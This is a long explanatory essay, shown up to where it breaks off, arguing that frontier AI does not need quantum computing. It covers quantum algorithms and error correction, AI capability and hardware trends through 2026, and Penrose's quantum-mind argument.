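# Does frontier AI need quantum computing, and what do quantum timelines mean for AI forecasts?

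## What can a quantum computer do, and what would it mean for AI to need one?

A quantum computer computes with the quantum states of small physical systems, such as ions, atoms or superconducting circuits. Classical hardware, meaning the ordinary digital chips (CPUs, GPUs and TPUs) in phones and data centres, computes with bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general AI models at a given time, train and run entirely on classical hardware. Many people still expect AI to need quantum computers eventually. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) reports that people ask him whether it will, and he answers no.

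Whether he is right depends on what quantum computers are good at, which is fewer things than their reputation suggests. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. His *Before we start on quantum* (2026) describes the technology as a strange new way of harnessing nature to compute, which speeds up certain tasks dramatically and does little for others.

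### Qubits, interference and measurement

The quantum counterpart of the bit is the qubit. Its state consists of two numbers, the amplitudes, one attached to the outcome 0 and the other to the outcome 1:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, with |α|² + |β|² = 1.

The amplitudes are complex numbers, and a qubit is in a superposition when neither is zero. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition, leaving the qubit in the observed state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006, revised 2024) cites Alexander Holevo's 1973 theorem that nobody can extract more than one bit of information from a single qubit, however precisely its amplitudes are set.

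The joint state of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible readings, which comes to about a quadrillion amplitudes for 50 qubits. Measuring those 50 qubits returns only one string of 50 bits, and the other amplitudes are lost. Most popular accounts get this wrong, because the large number makes it sound as if the machine holds a quadrillion answers and could check them all.

What makes amplitudes useful is that, unlike probabilities, they can be negative, so that two contributions to the same outcome can cancel. Peter Shor, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, illustrates this with a small example, which simplifies to one qubit. Take a gate (an elementary operation) that turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Given either |0⟩ or |1⟩, it produces a qubit that reads 0 half the time. Now give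 it the superposition (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The result is

½(|0⟩ + |1⟩) − ½(|0⟩ − |1⟩) = |1⟩.

The two contributions to 0 cancel and the two contributions to 1 add up, an effect called interference, so measuring after the gate always gives 1. If the input had a plus sign instead of a minus, the result would always be 0, even though measuring either input before the gate gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden coin that was 0 or 1 all along would still be fifty-fifty after the gate in both cases.

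A quantum algorithm is a sequence of gates that uses interference. As Aaronson explained in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Quantum Computing So Hard to Explain?* (2021), the designer must make the contributions to each wrong answer cancel while those to the right answer reinforce one another, without knowing which answer is right. This is possible for some problems, but nobody knows how to do it for many others.

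### Two kinds of speedup

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, worked out what happens when a quantum computer just "tries all the answers at once". They considered the simplest search problem, finding one marked item among N with no clue where it is. If the computer puts all N candidates into an equal superposition, checks them together and measures, its chance of finding the marked item is 1/N, the same as a single blind guess.

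Lov Grover found a better procedure in 1996. The check flips the sign of the marked item's amplitude, and a second operation turns this difference in sign into a difference in size, making the marked amplitude roughly three times as large as the others. Each further round increases it by about the same amount. Since the probability is the square of the amplitude, k rounds give a success probability of about 4k²/N while k is small, compared with k/N for k classical guesses. The search therefore takes on the order of √N rounds, or roughly a million for a trillion items, while a classical search takes on the order of N guesses. Bennett and colleagues proved that this is essentially the best any quantum algorithm can do when the problem has no structure to exploit.

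Shor's algorithm, of 1994, gains far more on far fewer problems. Its target is factoring: given a large number N that is the product of two primes, find the primes. The trick is to turn factoring into a question about repetition. Choose a number y that shares no factor with N and list the remainders of y, y², y³ and so on after division by N. The list eventually repeats, and the length r of the repeating block usually gives the factors away. With N = 15 and y = 7, the remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start over, so r = 4. Half of that is 2, and 7² = 49. The neighbours of 49 are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (If r is odd, or in one other unlucky case, one starts again with another y.)

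For a number with hundreds of digits, the block is far too long to write out, and no known classical method finds its length, r, in a feasible time. Shor's algorithm computes the remainders in superposition, then applies a transformation that makes the amplitudes largely cancel except at readings that reveal r. The number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits. Superposition helps here because r is a property of the whole list of remainders, whereas Grover's problem is only to find where one item lies.

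People usually call this speedup exponential, although the best classical factoring methods are already somewhat better than exponential (but much worse than polynomial). More importantly, nobody has proved that a fast classical method does not exist. Grover's speedup is smaller, but for unstructured search it is proven to hold against every possible classical method. Aaronson, in *Better late than never* (2011), contrasts a conjectured exponential speedup for a few highly specific problems with a merely quadratic one for a much wider class.

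RSA, one of the most widely used public-key cryptosystems, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number of this kind. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms (working out how many times someone repeated a known operation, given the start and the result), which Shor's algorithm also solves. A code-breaking quantum computer, which specialists call "cryptographically relevant", is one large and reliable enough to break the keys in actual use. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which consists of public-key schemes that run on classical hardware and are based on problems for which no efficient quantum attack is known.

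Quantum computers would matter much more for AI if they could efficiently solve hard search and optimisation problems in general. Many of these problems, including routing and scheduling, are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. According to the survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008), there is "little hope and no indication whatsoever" that quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. This limit is also a conjecture. The theorem of Bennett and colleagues rules out only methods that ignore a problem's structure, and they say that a cleverer method could still exist.

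A better growth rate also doesn't guarantee a faster answer. On small inputs the quantum method is typically slower and more expensive, and it becomes faster only past a crossover point, the problem size or running time at which the two methods take equally long. Sometimes the advantage disappears because somebody finds a classical algorithm that does nearly as well. Researchers call this dequantization, and it has happened repeatedly.

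### From physical qubits to logical qubits

All of the above assumes qubits that do what the algorithm requires. Real qubits drift, and stray fields or warm objects nearby can in effect measure them and ruin the superposition, which is called decoherence. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues, 2025) reports that a circuit for adding 4-bit numbers on a chip from the company IQM gets the sum right in only 70 to 80% of runs.

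In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), a December keynote published by Quantum Frontiers, the physicist John Preskill said that current quantum computers can run computations with thousands of two-qubit gates. Their error rates are approaching one in a thousand per gate. A wide range of useful applications would take billions or trillions of gates. At one error per thousand gates, a billion-gate program would have about a million errors.

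Engineers protect a classical bit by copying it and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits because, as *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) notes, no operation can copy an unknown quantum state. Engineers also can't look at the qubits to see which one went wrong, because looking is a measurement. Instead, they can spread one qubit's amplitudes over several qubits and make only measurements whose results reveal nothing about the amplitudes.

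The tutorial *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) works through the simplest version, which turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. This is a single entangled state, not three copies of the original. The machine then measures whether the first two qubits agree and whether the last two agree. If only the first pair disagrees, the first qubit has flipped. If only the second pair disagrees, the third has flipped, and if both pairs disagree, the middle one has. The measurements don't reveal whether the qubits are 000 or 111, so α and β survive and a correction can restore the state.

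The outcomes of these checks make up the error syndrome. The checks also turn continuous noise into discrete errors, as *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) points out. A qubit that has rotated slightly off course is partly flipped and partly not, and the check forces it to be one or the other. The three-qubit code catches only flips between 0 and 1. Errors can also occur in the sign of an amplitude, so practical codes use more qubits to guard against both. These codes also need a decoder, a classical program that infers the errors from the syndromes and has to keep up as new syndromes arrive.

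Each hardware unit in such a scheme is a physical qubit, and the protected unit that they jointly encode is a logical qubit. Extra physical qubits introduce more errors, so adding them may not help. The threshold theorem, from the 1990s, shows that if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, larger codes can make the logical error rate as low as desired. The theorem assumes noise that is neither too strong nor too strongly correlated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some critics doubt large machines will meet these conditions. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) showed the predicted improvement in a hardware memory that used 101 physical qubits to hold one logical qubit. Storing a logical qubit is still some way short of a fault-tolerant quantum computer, which corrects errors while it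 computes and can therefore run long programs.

### What classical computers can simulate

A quantum computer can run any classical program. The standard proof uses the Toffoli gate, which acts on three qubits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Toffoli gates can be combined to reproduce any classical circuit. The gate takes a lot of resources under error correction, and the number of Toffoli gates is a common measure of a quantum algorithm's length. But there is rarely a reason to run classical programs this way. Orzel observes that a quantum computer would take the same steps as a classical chip, only far more slowly, because no quantum technology flips bits at anything like the classical rate.

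The converse, that a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, matters more for AI. The direct method stores every amplitude and updates the list after each gate. De Raedt and colleagues, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre and NVIDIA, used it for the first full simulation of a universal 50-qubit quantum computer. At the usual 16 bytes per amplitude, 32 qubits take 64 GiB of memory, about what a good workstation has. Fifty qubits take 16,384 TiB, which was too much even for JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. The team therefore compressed each amplitude to 2 bytes, which generally loses some precision, and spread the list over 16,384 of JUPITER's processors. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so 60 qubits would need about a thousand times as much as 50. At 300 qubits, there are more amplitudes than atoms in the observable universe.

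These figures are for an arbitrary circuit. Less demanding methods exist where the qubits are only weakly entangled, and some have handled special circuits of up to 100 qubits. A simulation can also use less memory by running longer. Bennett and colleagues recount Bernstein and Vazirani's theorem that a classical machine with a modest (polynomial) amount of memory can reproduce anything a quantum computer does efficiently, if it can run for long enough. The same theorem explains why no one has proved that quantum computers are faster in general. Such a proof would also settle whether polynomial memory is more powerful than polynomial time, which is a famous open problem. Aaronson stresses in a 2011 post that a classical machine can calculate everything a quantum one can, and that the belief that it sometimes needs exponentially longer is plausible and widely held but unproved.

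Quantum hardware can therefore be necessary only for speed, memory, or access to quantum data, not for making a problem computable at all. Quantum data are quantum states that come directly from a sensor or an experiment, and a classical computer can receive them only as measurement results. Preskill mentions a more modest link between quantum devices and AI. Classical AI models of certain strongly interacting materials have too little training data, and he expects data from quantum experiments and simulations to help fill the gap.

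### How a neural network is trained

To speed up AI, quantum hardware would mostly have to speed up matrix multiplication. A neural network is a very long formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are stored in large tables called matrices. To train a language model, the software reads a batch of text from storage and converts it into lists of numbers. It multiplies these by the first matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and repeats the process with the next matrix, layer by layer, until it produces a prediction of the next word or word fragment. It compares the prediction with the actual text, then works backwards through the layers, again mostly by matrix multiplication, to calculate what small change to each weight would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and starts on the next batch.

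A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and each weight is used in a multiplication for every word fragment. Large models have many such layers and process trillions of fragments. Engineers therefore divide the weights and data among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange partial results. The weights, data and partial results are all ordinary numbers that the chips can freely copy, store and send.

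Orzel says it is not at all clear that quantum computing would suit AI just because both involve a great deal of linear algebra, since AI may not use the kind for which a quantum approach takes fewer steps. Matrix multiplication is also not a hard problem in the sense that factoring is. The number of steps in the textbook method for multiplying two square matrices grows as the cube of their side, so there is no exponential growth for a quantum algorithm to avoid. Training is expensive because it requires so much matrix multiplication.

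### Three readings of the claim

"AI needs quantum computing" is at least three claims, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

The most radical claim is that intelligence itself depends on quantum effects, presumably in the brain, so no classical machine could have it. The simulation result weakens this claim, because even if neurons did perform quantum computations, a classical computer could in principle calculate the outcome. Someone who holds this view has to say either that the brain does something prohibitively slow to simulate, or that it relies on physics beyond what a quantum computer can do. Orzel is highly sceptical that quantum effects play a key role in thought, though this is an informed hunch rather than a measurement. He reasons that these effects are very fragile even in a laboratory, and a living brain is a far less controlled place.

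A more practical version is that AI progress on classical hardware will stall and only quantum computers can restart it. For this to be true, classical scaling would have to hit a limit, and a quantum computer would have to be able to do the blocked computation at a realistic size and cost. The first condition does not imply the second. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, AI developers would be worse off, but matrix multiplication would be no better suited to qubits. Orzel applies the same reasoning to Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, arguing that a tool for a narrow class of problems cannot replace general improvement in computing.

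Finally, the claim may mean only that quantum computers would be a useful accelerator for some part of AI work. This is much easier to believe, but "need" is then the wrong word, since AI could advance without them. This version of the claim still requires a quantum advantage, meaning a specific task that a quantum computer does with less time, memory or data than any known classical method, at a problem size that matters in practice.

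Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025) lists the main known applications as simulating quantum physics and chemistry, breaking much of the cryptography now in use, and eventually providing some modest benefits for optimisation, machine learning and other areas. He adds that it will probably be a while before those modest benefits give quantum computers a practical advantage. The detailed list of speedups changes as researchers find new quantum algorithms, or find classical ones that perform about as well as the old quantum ones, but he says the broad list is close to what it was 25 years ago.

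## Has AI progress needed anything beyond classical hardware?

The argument that AI will stall on classical hardware starts with the fact that AI models improve when developers train them with more computation. For decades, computation became cheaper because engineers could fit more transistors onto a chip, but this is getting harder. AI developers have compensated by buying more chips, so each generation of models costs more and uses more electricity to train. According to this argument, developers will eventually need another kind of computer because neither budgets nor power grids can grow at this rate forever.

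Under Moore's law, the number of transistors available for a given price doubles about every two years. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, this doubling has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure. A related trend ended much earlier. Smaller transistors used to need less power, so engineers could run chips faster without overheating them. According to an article from the engineering institution IET, this gain ran out around 2004, and clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since.

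The conclusion that quantum computers must take over is harder to justify, though it isn't new. In June 2024, Electronics360's *What experts don't tell you about quantum processor limitations* reported a view then circulating in the industry that slower growth in transistor density would probably stall progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or surpasses people in every area), and that quantum computing might power AGI instead. The article was sceptical of the quantum claim. Ford (2025), in *Good Bye Moore's Law, Hello AI Acceleration*, summarised a piece by the venture investor Karthee Madasamy, whose title said that as technology reaches its computing limits, quantum computing "must work". (Madasamy has backed the quantum computing company PsiQuantum.) The blogger jacwands goes furthest in *Without Quantum, We Can’t Physically Scale*, claiming that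 AI has depended on a single curve, Moore's law, for six decades and that classical computers have now reached their ceiling.

### AI capabilities since the forecasts

If slower transistor scaling were going to stall AI soon after 2024, the scores of new models should have flattened by now. No single benchmark (a standard set of test problems) is a good check, because the best models tend to score near the maximum within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI, and its scores then no longer show which model is better. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index and estimates how hard each is by using models that took more than one of them. The index has no maximum, and Epoch set its arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

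Claude 3.5 Sonnet happens to be a convenient starting point, since Anthropic released it eight days before the Electronics360 article appeared. Some of the scores that Epoch AI gives for leading models are:

| Model | Release | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
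| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 167. Recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the small gap between the last two models in the table means little, but a rise of 37 points in a little over two years is far too large to be noise. Epoch estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

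METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that METR expects the model to complete with a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it estimated at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

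These are mainly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria, and METR says AI agents do worse on messier work. Because of the 16-hour ceiling, the series also can't show whether growth has continued at the same pace since spring 2026.

In 14 months, AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, to solving almost all of it. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* says that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, and that by June GPT-5.5 had reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%. The first and last figures are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found many errors in the problem set and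 corrected it in June 2026. But even on the corrected set, the best score rose by more than 20 points between GPT-5.5, released in April, and Astra.

### The hardware behind these models

In its GPT-5.2 announcement, quoted by Wccftech, OpenAI wrote that Microsoft's Azure data centres and Nvidia GPUs, including the H100, H200 and GB200 NVL72, "underpin OpenAI's at-scale training infrastructure". Nvidia's Eassa gives the same account in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*.

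For Astra, OpenAI used more of the same. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the company's Stargate site in Texas. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*, Nvidia's chief executive identified them as Grace Blackwell systems and said that OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. (The article's text at one point counts 100,000 server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so that would be over seven million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, speaks of GPUs.)

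Other developers use different chips, but these are also classical. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), according to its model card. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it divides its work among Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Google also builds some of the world's leading quantum processors, so if they were useful for training Gemini, it would be well placed to know and would have good reason to advertise it.

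### Where the gains came from

The main ingredients of AI progress are well known, but nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much each contributed, because developers don't publish how much computation they spend on each stage of training. Eassa lists three points at which extra computation improves a model: during pre-training (when it learns to predict text), during post-training, and while it works on each answer. Nvidia profits from all three, but the list is uncontroversial.

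Post-training now includes a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. A reasoning model can use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one by working for longer. Specialists call the computation used in answering inference compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

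The timing suggests that these methods mattered a lot. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, which it says roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning models until September of that year. Epoch also gives a rate of 6 points a year for models that don't reason, against 14 for the frontier since April 2024. But the record-holders among the models that don't reason date from March 2023 to February 2025, so the comparison is partly between different periods.

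Better software has contributed as well, sometimes without any change to the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games that a player has to work out without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The weights were identical in both cases. (The lower figure is the fairer one for comparing models.)

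Efficiency has also improved faster than better transistors could explain. In OpenAI's simulations of computer-use tasks, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat the original by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's figures for its own products, but eleven weeks is far too short for a new generation of transistors. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate that the overall price of AI has fallen 13-fold a year. Competition may explain some of that, but a Moore's-law doubling every two years would explain a factor of only 1.4 a year.

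### Why slower transistor scaling did not stop AI

The amount of computation in a training run is a product of four things:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of that peak achieved × length of the run.

Transistor density affects only the second of these, and chip design affects it too. Designers have obtained far more arithmetic from a given number of transistors by specialising chips for matrix multiplication and using less precise numbers. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes 16 × 16 = 256 one-bit products, while two 8-bit numbers take 64, so the circuit can be about a quarter of the size. Lower precision causes larger rounding errors, which would often be a problem for ordinary scientific software, but neural networks tolerate them well.

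The World Economic Forum's *How the future of computing can make or break the AI revolution* (2019) called the end of Moore's law imminent and expected more specialised designs to improve performance without smaller transistors. It also described quantum computing as gaining ground. Seven years later, developers train every leading model on specialised classical chips.

Developers have also used more chips, which works because training divides well among them. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, roughly the rate Epoch has estimated in the past. If transistor density doubles every two years, it contributes a factor of about 1.4 to each year's growth, and everything else contributes a factor of about 2.8. If density then stopped improving, training computation would still grow about 2.8-fold a year as long as the other factors kept growing at the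 same rate.

jacwands is wrong that AI has followed a single curve. Smaller transistors stopped bringing power savings around 2004, before almost all the successes of modern neural networks. The more serious worry is that much of the factor of 2.8 comes from spending more money and building more data centres.

### The constraints to 2030

Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, if they were willing to pay for it. It found that electric power and chip production were the tightest limits.

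Power is the most visible constraint. A rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 100,000 of these GPUs need around 170 megawatts before cooling and other overheads. Google's Sycamore quantum processor draws about 26 kilowatts, mostly for cooling, according to Electronics360. That is less than a quarter of one rack's draw, so it doesn't support the site's claim that quantum processors would push AI's energy use even higher. It doesn't show that they would save energy either, because Sycamore can't do the rack's work. A quantum computer would reduce the energy needed for a given amount of training only if it had a much faster method for the matrix multiplication involved. Orzel adds that even if AI's linear algebra turned out to be the kind that suits a quantum computer, the machine would need better qubits, and orders of magnitude more of them, than exist today.

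Memory chips are scarce because each GPU needs very fast memory beside it to supply weights and data. Quantum computers are particularly unsuited to easing this shortage. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contains 8 trillion bits. By Holevo's theorem, a qubit yields at most one readable bit, so a quantum memory would need about 8 trillion reliable qubits for all the weights to be readable. A quantum algorithm might be able to work on data without reading all of it out, but copying the finished model to thousands of data centres requires the weights as ordinary numbers.

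Manufacturers can supply processors only as fast as they can build factories and package finished chips with their memory. That supply is still growing quickly. Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch wrote in October 2026 that the computing capacity now being added could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. A quantum computer would ease the shortage only if it could take over work from GPUs. It also needs its own classical electronics to control the qubits and decode errors.

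Data is a different limit, because the supply of good human writing is finite and a faster computer of any kind doesn't add to it. Reinforcement learning helps in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and software can check them. Preskill hopes for data from quantum experiments, which would help models of materials but wouldn't provide more novels, legal opinions or computer programs.

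The remaining limit is money, and it may be the first to constrain training. Investors will pay for larger training runs only while they expect larger returns. Quantum computing would help if it made training cheaper, but at present it is an additional research expense and does no training work. Bain's *Technology Report* estimates that quantum computers stable enough to replace classical hardware for training and running generative AI are at least 10 to 15 years away. That is well after 2030, and the machines would also need an algorithm that made the replacement worthwhile.

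There is some evidence that none of these limits will stop progress in the near term. According to Globaia's summary, METR's November 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. METR looked at only one company, said that much of the assessment was a matter of judgement, and acknowledged that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. In the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

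### A different architecture is not a different kind of computer

Some prominent critics think that today's AI is on the wrong track. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His view, like the case for quantum computing, implies that more of the same won't be enough, but he wants to change the architecture (how the network is arranged and what it learns to predict) rather than the hardware. He favors systems that learn a model of the physical world, largely from video, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions in an abstract form, without generating every word or pixel. His research groups have trained such systems on ordinary GPUs.

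There is evidence that current AI models are missing something. Epoch AI tested whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they struggle to learn from experience. People do this all the time. Current models may not gain the same ability from any amount of additional text or reinforcement learning, though a new way of storing and updating memories might provide it. That would be a change in software design, and nothing in the result suggests that models need a calculation GPUs can't perform.

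AI has changed architecture before without changing its type of hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced earlier designs from 2017 onwards, partly because it made better use of GPUs. So LeCun may be right about language models and classical hardware may still be sufficient. His view would favour quantum computing only if someone proposed an architecture that was both better than the present ones and impractical to run on classical hardware.

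At the other extreme, Brockman told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. If he were right, human-level AI would already exist on classical chips, so it would not need quantum computing. But he has an obvious interest in saying so, and he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI.

### Could progress still slow down?

There are good arguments that AI progress will slow. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. One of his concerns is that reinforcement learning uses computation inefficiently. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every word fragment it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may produce many thousands of fragments and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

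*METR Time Horizons* makes the related argument that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the training budget, but won't be able to once it is a large part. For example, if it takes up 1% of the budget, a tenfold increase raises the whole budget by only 9%. If it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the whole budget five and a half times as large. The post therefore expects time horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Similarly, Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump to Claude Mythos may have come from an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic can't sustain.

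These arguments deserve more weight than the ones about transistors because they identify which source of growth will run out and roughly when. The index scores up to Astra don't yet show the slowdown, but Ord's date hasn't arrived. Extrapolating the trend can't show whether growth will slow. METR says it has seen no evidence of slowing growth in time horizons, but it also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data so far would lead to very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

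A slowdown of the kind Ord expects would still not be a reason to turn to quantum computers. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate so many attempts, and generating them is again mostly matrix multiplication. Developers would have much more readily available classical options, such as those Bain mentions: chips designed specifically for training or running AI, new forms of memory and better packaging.

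Some future AI system may need a computation that would be too expensive to run on classical hardware. AI's success on classical hardware up to 2026 doesn't rule that out, just as the success of propeller aircraft didn't show that propellers would be enough for supersonic flight. But engineers could explain why propellers worked poorly near the speed of sound and why jets would do better. Nobody has yet identified a step in AI where classical chips fail and a quantum computer is known to succeed.

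## Does human-level intelligence depend on quantum effects in the brain?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks people can understand mathematics but no classical chip ever will, however large. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he argued that human thought is not a computation and depends on an undiscovered physical process in the brain. If he is right, progress on classical hardware will never produce human-level intelligence.

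### Penrose's argument

The argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a machine to list all the theorems one by one. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that for any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, there is an arithmetical statement, G(F), that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. He also showed that if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

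The philosopher John Lucas used this theorem in 1959 to argue that minds are not machines. Penrose's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a fixed algorithm produces every mathematical truth that human mathematicians can in principle establish. This algorithm amounts to a formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods of proof, so they accept that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's reasoning, they can then see that G(F) is true.
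4. F cannot prove G(F), so mathematicians have established a truth that the algorithm can't produce. This contradicts the first step.

Penrose concludes that no such algorithm exists. Mathematical understanding would then be non-computable, meaning no program could reproduce it, even with unlimited time and memory. He extends the conclusion to conscious understanding in general, since mathematicians' brains presumably work the same way as everyone else's.

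Most scholars reject the argument, often at the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove this conditional statement itself. To conclude that G(F) is true, mathematicians have to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows that human reasoners are consistent. Even Gottlob Frege, one of the most careful logicians of his time, tried to base arithmetic on a system in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

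Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they would accept as beyond doubt after enough reflection. But this assumes that their corrected beliefs are consistent, which is what the critics question. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes the reply look weaker still, because it shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If mathematicians followed a consistent algorithm, they would be unable to prove it consistent, which is roughly the position they are in now. A proof would also require them to know which algorithm they were following. A full description of a brain's algorithm would be enormously long, and nobody could find it by introspection.

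### Why a quantum computer would not be enough

Even if the argument were sound, it would not show that AI needs quantum computers. A classical machine can simulate any quantum computer given enough time, so Gödel's theorem limits both in the same way. The randomness of quantum measurement doesn't change this, because a classical program can calculate the probability of each result.

Penrose therefore needs new physics. He proposes that gravity makes large superpositions collapse by themselves, and that the outcome is neither random nor computable. Neither idea has much support. According to *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024), no laboratory has observed a collapse caused by gravity, though the first experiments have looked for one. Nor has anyone written down a law that determines the outcomes non-computably, so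 non-computability is so far only a property that Penrose wants a future theory to have.

A machine with the kind of understanding Penrose describes would have to use this new process. A better quantum computer of the usual kind would not help, because its designers try to prevent collapse until the calculation is finished.

### The microtubule proposal

Penrose also needed a place in the brain where such collapses could happen. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested microtubules, the hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Microtubule walls are made of a protein called tubulin, which can take more than one shape. In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes and then collapse together, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

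The theory gives a formula for how long the superposition lasts before it collapses:

t = ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of mass. More tubulins mean a larger E_G and a quicker collapse. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, explain that Penrose and Hameroff first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second. This required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons.

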